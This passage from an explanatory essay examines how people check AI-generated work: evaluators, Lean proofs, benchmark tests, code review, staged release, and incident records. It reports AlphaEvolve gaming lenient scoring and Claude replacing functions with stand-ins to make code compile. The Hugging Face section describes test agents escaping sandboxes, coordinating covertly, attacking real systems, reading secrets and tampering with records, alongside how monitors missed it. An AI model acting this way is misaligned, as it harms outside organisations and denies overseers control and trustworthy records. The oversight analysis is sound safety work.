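Cleaning can also leave too few questions for precise comparisons. *OptiSkill* (2026) uses only 42 validated questions from IndustryOR. If a system gets 60% of such questions right, its score on 42 of them has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points, so a five-point lead over another system could easily be due to chance.

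### Catching errors that produce no message

One way to find a missing constraint is to change a number in the problem and see whether the answer changes. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes ReLoop, a 2026 method that does this. For the bakery, a program could change "twice as many loaves" to "three times as many" and solve each model again.

| Owner's rule in the model | Profit with "twice" | Profit with "three times" |
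|---|---|---|
| Correct | $1,000 | $960 |
| Reversed | $1,120 | $1,142 |
| Left out | $1,200 | $1,200 |

If the model omits the rule, making the rule stricter doesn't change the profit, which reveals the fault. If the model reverses the rule, the profit does change, so a test that looks for any change would pass the model. Checking the direction of the change reveals the error, because making a rule stricter can never raise the best possible profit.

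The test can also raise false alarms. If cakes earned $3, the correct model's profit would stay at $800 however strict the rule was, because the best plan contains no cakes. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that ReLoop raised the share of correct models from 22.6% to 31.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus, which left more than two-thirds wrong.

Another method, SAC-Opt, reconstructs the requirements from the code, compares them with the original description, and repairs the parts that don't match. The survey reports a 21.9% improvement on complex linear problems. *SemOPT* trains a reward model to score how faithful code is to the description, then uses those scores to guide the search for a better version. A long search might find code that exploits errors in the reward model.

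Simply asking a language model to correct itself is less reliable. According to the survey, models switch between correct and incorrect formulations or rewrite code that was already right, much as human reviewers sometimes make good recommendations worse.

These methods all compare the code with a written description, so none of them would have added the salt limit that Dantzig had not thought to write down.

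A planner who questions the result might notice such an omission. In 2023, Microsoft researchers introduced OptiGuide, a system that lets planners ask about a solver's plan in plain English, and tried it on the company's cloud supply chain. A language model turns the question into a change to the optimization model, the solver runs again, and the language model reports the difference. If the bakery's owner asked what her rule about loaves costs, a system like this would report $200 a day.

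This lets people who can't write equations do what-if analysis, but the language model can mistranslate a question just as it can mistranslate a problem. The explanations also describe only the optimization model. If the owner asked why the reversed plan has so many cakes, the system could correctly answer that cakes earn more per minute of oven time, without revealing that her rule was the wrong way round.

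### AlphaEvolve's readable programs

A language model can also search for a program that solves a problem directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs. A language model writes altered versions of the better ones, an evaluator scores them, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator. The language model is opaque, but the programs it writes are ordinary code.

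Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. Each job needs processing power and memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what is left of the other. For example, if a machine has 10 free processors and 10 GB of free memory, two jobs that each need 2 processors and 5 GB will use all the memory and leave 6 processors idle. AlphaEvolve produced a short scoring rule for choosing a machine for each job. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

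Google's engineers had also considered a method based on deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. They preferred AlphaEvolve's rule partly because it performed better, and partly because they could understand it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. Reading such a rule also covers more than reading plans, because one rule makes every assignment in a data centre, and people couldn't inspect all of those individually.

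The 0.7% is Google's own figure, and it measures only recovered resources, which are not all that engineers care about. If the evaluator's score had left out how quickly urgent jobs start, for instance, engineers could have learned from the code how the rule works, but not that the score was incomplete.

Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who later used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, reported that it exploited weaknesses in the scoring rules. For example, it found degenerate solutions, or approximate ones that passed because the scoring was too lenient.

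Suppose the task is to find the curve with the lowest average between 0 and 1 that never goes below zero. The best answer is a flat line at zero. If the evaluator checks the curve only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it will accept

f(x) = −sin²(10πx),

which is zero at all eleven points but falls to −1 between them. Its average is −0.5, so it beats the flat line. Multiplying it by a million would improve the score a million times. Checking more points would stop this particular curve, but a similar one that wiggles faster would pass. A reliable evaluator has to prove that the curve stays above zero everywhere.

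Reading the program would help in this case, because a mathematician would recognize the trick from the formula. Specifying in advance what the evaluator should require is harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and ways of scoring that would guide it to valid solutions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

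A machine can do much more of the checking for mathematical proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program verifies that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or an opaque network wrote the proof. Extra search does no harm, because even a million attempts to prove a false theorem will all fail unless the checker has a bug.

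People still have to read the theorem and its definitions to check that the code states what they wanted to prove. They also have to check that the proof adds no assumptions and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that lets the writer skip a step. These checks usually take far less work than following the proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports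 that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, including by repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate could be higher, since few people could have read the rest so quickly, or lower, since some of the revisions were minor.

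The number of problems the model tried also matters. As an invented example, suppose it solved 350 of the 4,000 and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the others. That would give about 37 wrong proofs, nearly a tenth of all the problems that looked solved. Lean would reject all of these, while a human referee would have to find the mistake in each one.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't verified. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him,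 and only one had a Lean proof. Lean can't check whether a result is new or worth having, so people still have to do that.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had relied on experts alone to check proofs. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it published attempts at ten research problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from specialists, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely correct but accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong. Experts could not give 722 manuscripts the close attention they could give ten attempts.

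### When the checked proof isn't the written one

A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared parts of the two and found that they didn't match.

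Their simplest example of the danger uses the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. Asked to translate the proof into Lean, Astra instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted Astra's proof even though the written proof it was supposed to translate was false.

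The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work was subtler. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function with m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review because its intermediate steps may contain errors. OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times.

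This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but the Lean proof offers less protection than it seems to for mathematicians who want to learn from the argument or reuse one of its lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose, because the prose is often ambiguous. People can still check a particular translation, but they have a reason not to leave that job entirely to another language model.

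OpenAI handled its next big claim more cautiously. In October it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. The delay gives the reviewers time, but outsiders can't look for errors until the proof is released.

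### Tests that reject correct programs

Most software comes without a formal proof, so developers check it with tests, and these can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A language model receives the code and a description of something to fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

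In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

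| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One test required a function called "get_annotation", although that name never appeared in the description. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. Another problem came from a change that fixed three faults. Its tests covered all three, but its description included only one.

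The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct programs make problems harder to solve, so this selection was bound to turn up many such tests. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, which is still a lot for a set in which three experts had approved every problem. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

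Some models had already seen information about the test problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problem descriptions, so a higher score could be due to better memory rather than better programming.

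OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, while conceding that it wasn't perfect either. Tests that accept faulty programs make a problem look easy, so problems with such tests would mostly be among the 362 that OpenAI left out of its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

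## Records of deployed AI: review capacity, speed and pilot runs

Automated tests can check code about as fast as AI systems write it, but people can't read it that fast. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to human review at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, and it gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

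By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Other things also changed over that period, so He and colleagues' main estimate of the effect of AI use is lower, at 1.46 times.

There were also more developers, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers, which covered 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. The table shows these changes for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

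| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes without human review.

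### What flat revert rates can show

Reduced review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly.

The merge rate says little, because a lenient reviewer merges more. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after a fault has got through. The detection-rate model, in which a share p·(1 − r·s) of all outputs is defective and gets through, shows how much they can reveal. Suppose that 5% of changes are defective, and that people review 89% of changes in early 2025 and 68% in April 2026. (The 5% and the detection rates in the table are invented.)

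| Share of defects that reviewers catch | Defective changes released, early 2025 | Defective changes released, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, falling to 50% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 40%, falling to 30% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

If human review had been catching nearly all defects, cutting it back would have more than tripled the share released, and reverts would probably have jumped. Reverts did not jump, so either people had been missing many of these defects, or the AI reviewers caught the ones people no longer did, or AI wrote cleaner code. If people had been catching only 40% of defects, the share released would have risen by about a quarter, which could easily be hidden by monthly variation in the revert rate.

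A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that will be very hard to maintain in two years. He and colleagues therefore claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Even if the share of faulty code stayed constant, the number of faults would have risen, because the company was merging nearly three times as much code. The company could test its reviewers more directly by planting known faults in pull requests.

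Other records also show declining or absent human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations with AI projects and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on pull requests with and without signs of AI. Only 17% showed such signs by the end, so some of the code counted as human was probably written by AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Many of these projects have few available reviewers, so AI is not the only cause.

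However, reviewers don't seem to approve code with less scrutiny merely because AI wrote it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, although people merged them faster. A comparison by He and colleagues of pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month also found slightly more comments on AI-written ones, which took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The shortage of attention at the company affected everything its reviewers had to read.

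### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner merged a code change that nobody could have read in full. He had used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program he created to run and package JavaScript code, from the language Zig into Rust. The translation covered all 535,496 lines and took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in a good result.

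The change added just over a million lines. At ten lines a minute, one person would need 42 working weeks to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, but he relied mainly on other checks:

- He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong.
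- Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, had to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests really ran and that nobody had deleted any.

When one of these checks failed, Sumner usually changed the instructions that had produced the bad code instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage he asked for every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude achieved this partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner had left out a constraint, much as Dantzig had, and he noticed because Claude had written suspiciously long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

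Sumner merged the new version of Bun on May 14 and offered it to volunteers as a preview. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began using it on June 17. The software developer Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, found the names of 563 Rust files inside, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 old ones.

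Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the programmers had placed an instruction inside a safety check. Zig always carries out such an instruction, but Rust drops this kind of check, and everything in it, from the finished product. The developers' test version still worked. Someone reading the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have approved that line, so a full human reading might not have caught the fault either.

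A port is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the tests didn't depend on the programming language. UPS had a similar advantage when it compared new routes with its base routes. A program that does something new has no earlier version to compare it with, and its tests cover only the requirements somebody thought to specify.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

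Software can act too fast for human review even when it isn't opaque. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Its software was conventional code that people had written and others could read, not AI.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the fault. Knight had prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that morning, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it back on. The old code no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders.

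Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old code. Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and couldn't stop the orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old code there too.

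The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. At the average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million within the first second, too soon for a person to react but not for an automatic stop.

A more careful review beforehand might also have prevented the loss. The SEC notes that a second technician could have found the missed server with a simple check. Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking what else could send bad orders, much as Dantzig limited bran and then got a diet heavy in molasses. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to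 an SEC press release (2013).

In Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions, trading is tactical and too fast for people to approve each order. They can instead set limits in advance and have a machine enforce them.

Bun, by contrast, combined an opaque system with a slow release. The system wrote the code at up to 1,300 lines a minute, but Claude Code didn't use it until 34 days after the merge, which left time to find faults before most users depended on the program.

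### Staged release

Software companies often release a new version to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Developers call this a canary release, and it is the closest equivalent to a pilot run in operations research. It limits how many people a fault can harm and gives the developer results from real use.

A larger trial is more likely to reveal a rare fault, provided someone notices the fault when it occurs. If uses are independent, a fault that affects one use in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a trial of 1,000 uses, and a 95% chance in a trial of 30,000.

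A trial must also exercise the part of the system that is new. Knight installed its code in stages, starting five days before the failure, but no real orders of the new kind could reach it until the exchange's program began. All the servers then started handling those orders on the same morning, so the staged installation did not provide a staged trial.

AI companies test a model internally before releasing it, so they can hold it back if they find a problem. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying the release of Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because the model wasn't public yet, OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards first, much as UPS repaired its routing software before drivers had to use it.

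The delay doesn't show how often internal tests catch a dangerous model, for the same reason that UPS's success doesn't give a detection rate. Astra's capabilities were also only one of two reasons OpenAI gave for stronger safeguards in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was an internal test that had already caused serious harm.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had put them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had not given them internet access or any way to communicate with one another.

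The agents found ways to do both. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

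As at Knight, there had been warnings. The dates in the table come from Axios and OpenAI.

| Date | What people or monitors saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders who later handled the security response didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
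| July 5 | Staff opened a security incident after an outage | They repaired the affected service and resumed the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection a day later |

OpenAI's delay seems to have happened mainly because nobody was reading the agents' reasoning, much like a low r in the detection-rate model. Many agents wrote openly in their reasoning about attacking a real company, and some noted that this was probably unauthorized, so opacity doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning but hadn't switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this estimate may be too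 optimistic because OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI had also left out other safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. In later tests, it found that the instructions and software it normally puts around ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A test without safeguards is therefore more dangerous to run and a poor guide to how the finished product behaves.

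Some of the ExploitGym tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A linear solver given an impossible problem stops and reports that no plan meets the constraints. The agents rarely gave up, and looked instead for solutions outside the limits OpenAI had set. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded models for similar behaviour.

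The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring.

Human reviewers also struggled to investigate what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. Reading eight hours a day, the three would have had less than seven minutes for each record. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated were also false in places because the agents under investigation had tampered with them, though only on a small scale.

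OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test carried on because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have helped with an attack that took days, but at Knight Capital 30 of the 45 minutes would have passed before the deadline. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

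### Three breaches in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside company had set up the test environments incorrectly.

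The news site The State of AI reports that the first breaches dated from April and that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed them. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months.

About one run in 23,500 involved a breach. If breaches had been independent, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including one. But they weren't independent, since four of the six breaches affected the same organization. Checking whether each test environment could reach the internet would have taken far less work than reading thousands of runs, and would have exposed the fault before any model used the environment.

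OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, and at least some recognized that they were outside their task. Anthropic's models, by contrast, were following their instructions, but the instructions wrongly described where they were operating. That mistake is closer to the errors in UPS's maps, although a wrong map only made a driver late.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. This would help with selective publication, since Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after a competitor had reported one.

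### What kept the UPS trials safe

UPS's first routing software failed its road tests without hurting anyone. Staff drove a car without making real deliveries, so a bad route wasted only part of a day. The software could display a route on a tablet but couldn't steer the car or change its contents, so nobody had to build a barrier to contain it.

| | UPS road test | Bun port | ExploitGym test |
|---|---|---|---|
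| Task | Put one day's stops in order | Translate an existing program | Exploit a weakness in assigned software |
| What the system could do | Display a route | Edit code and run commands | Run commands in a sandbox |
| Who put the result into use | Staff in a car | Sumner, by merging it | The agents acted directly |
| Main protection | The software had no way to act | Tests, then a delay before wide use | A barrier around the agents |

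A test of hacking ability can't fully copy UPS's arrangement, because the model has to attack something. The model could use the same ability to get through the barrier around the test, so the trial is most dangerous when the model does best. That is a reason to protect such tests more than a finished product, but both companies protected them less. A network with no physical connection to the outside would come closer to the UPS trials than a software barrier does.

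As designed, the ExploitGym agents resembled bounded AI services, since each had a single task, a separate workspace and restrictions on what it could reach. But the message board gave them a shared memory that outlasted individual runs, and by pooling their work they gained resources that OpenAI hadn't assigned to any one of them. Some set aside their own tasks to help the group. The breach shows that a narrow assignment isn't enough to make a capable agent a bounded service. It doesn't refute Drexler's proposal, which depends on limits like these holding.

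Sumner had a similar but harmless problem. His copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with one another's work, and some of Bun's tests used so much memory and disk space that they crashed the machine. He wrote that the tests needed stronger isolation than a request could provide, and had the operating system limit their memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space several times.

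### A narrow service with human approval

Bun also has a service much closer to the classical arrangement. A program continuously feeds unusual input to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. When something breaks, it sends the case to Claude, which writes a pull request that reproduces and fixes the fault. People then review the pull request.

By July 2026, according to Sumner, the program had run these parts of Bun 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests for people to review. That is roughly two a week in the eight weeks after the port, so the reviewers had time to read every one. Each came with a demonstration of the fault, which made it easier to check whether the fix worked.

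Sumner doesn't say how many of the 15 the reviewers rejected or changed, so we can't tell from this record how carefully they read. At the company He et al. studied, people also approved pull requests, often without comment. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Bun's bug fixes amount to two pull requests a week, so approving them takes people little time. But the company He et al. studied would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had to keep human review at 89% without giving each reviewer more to do.
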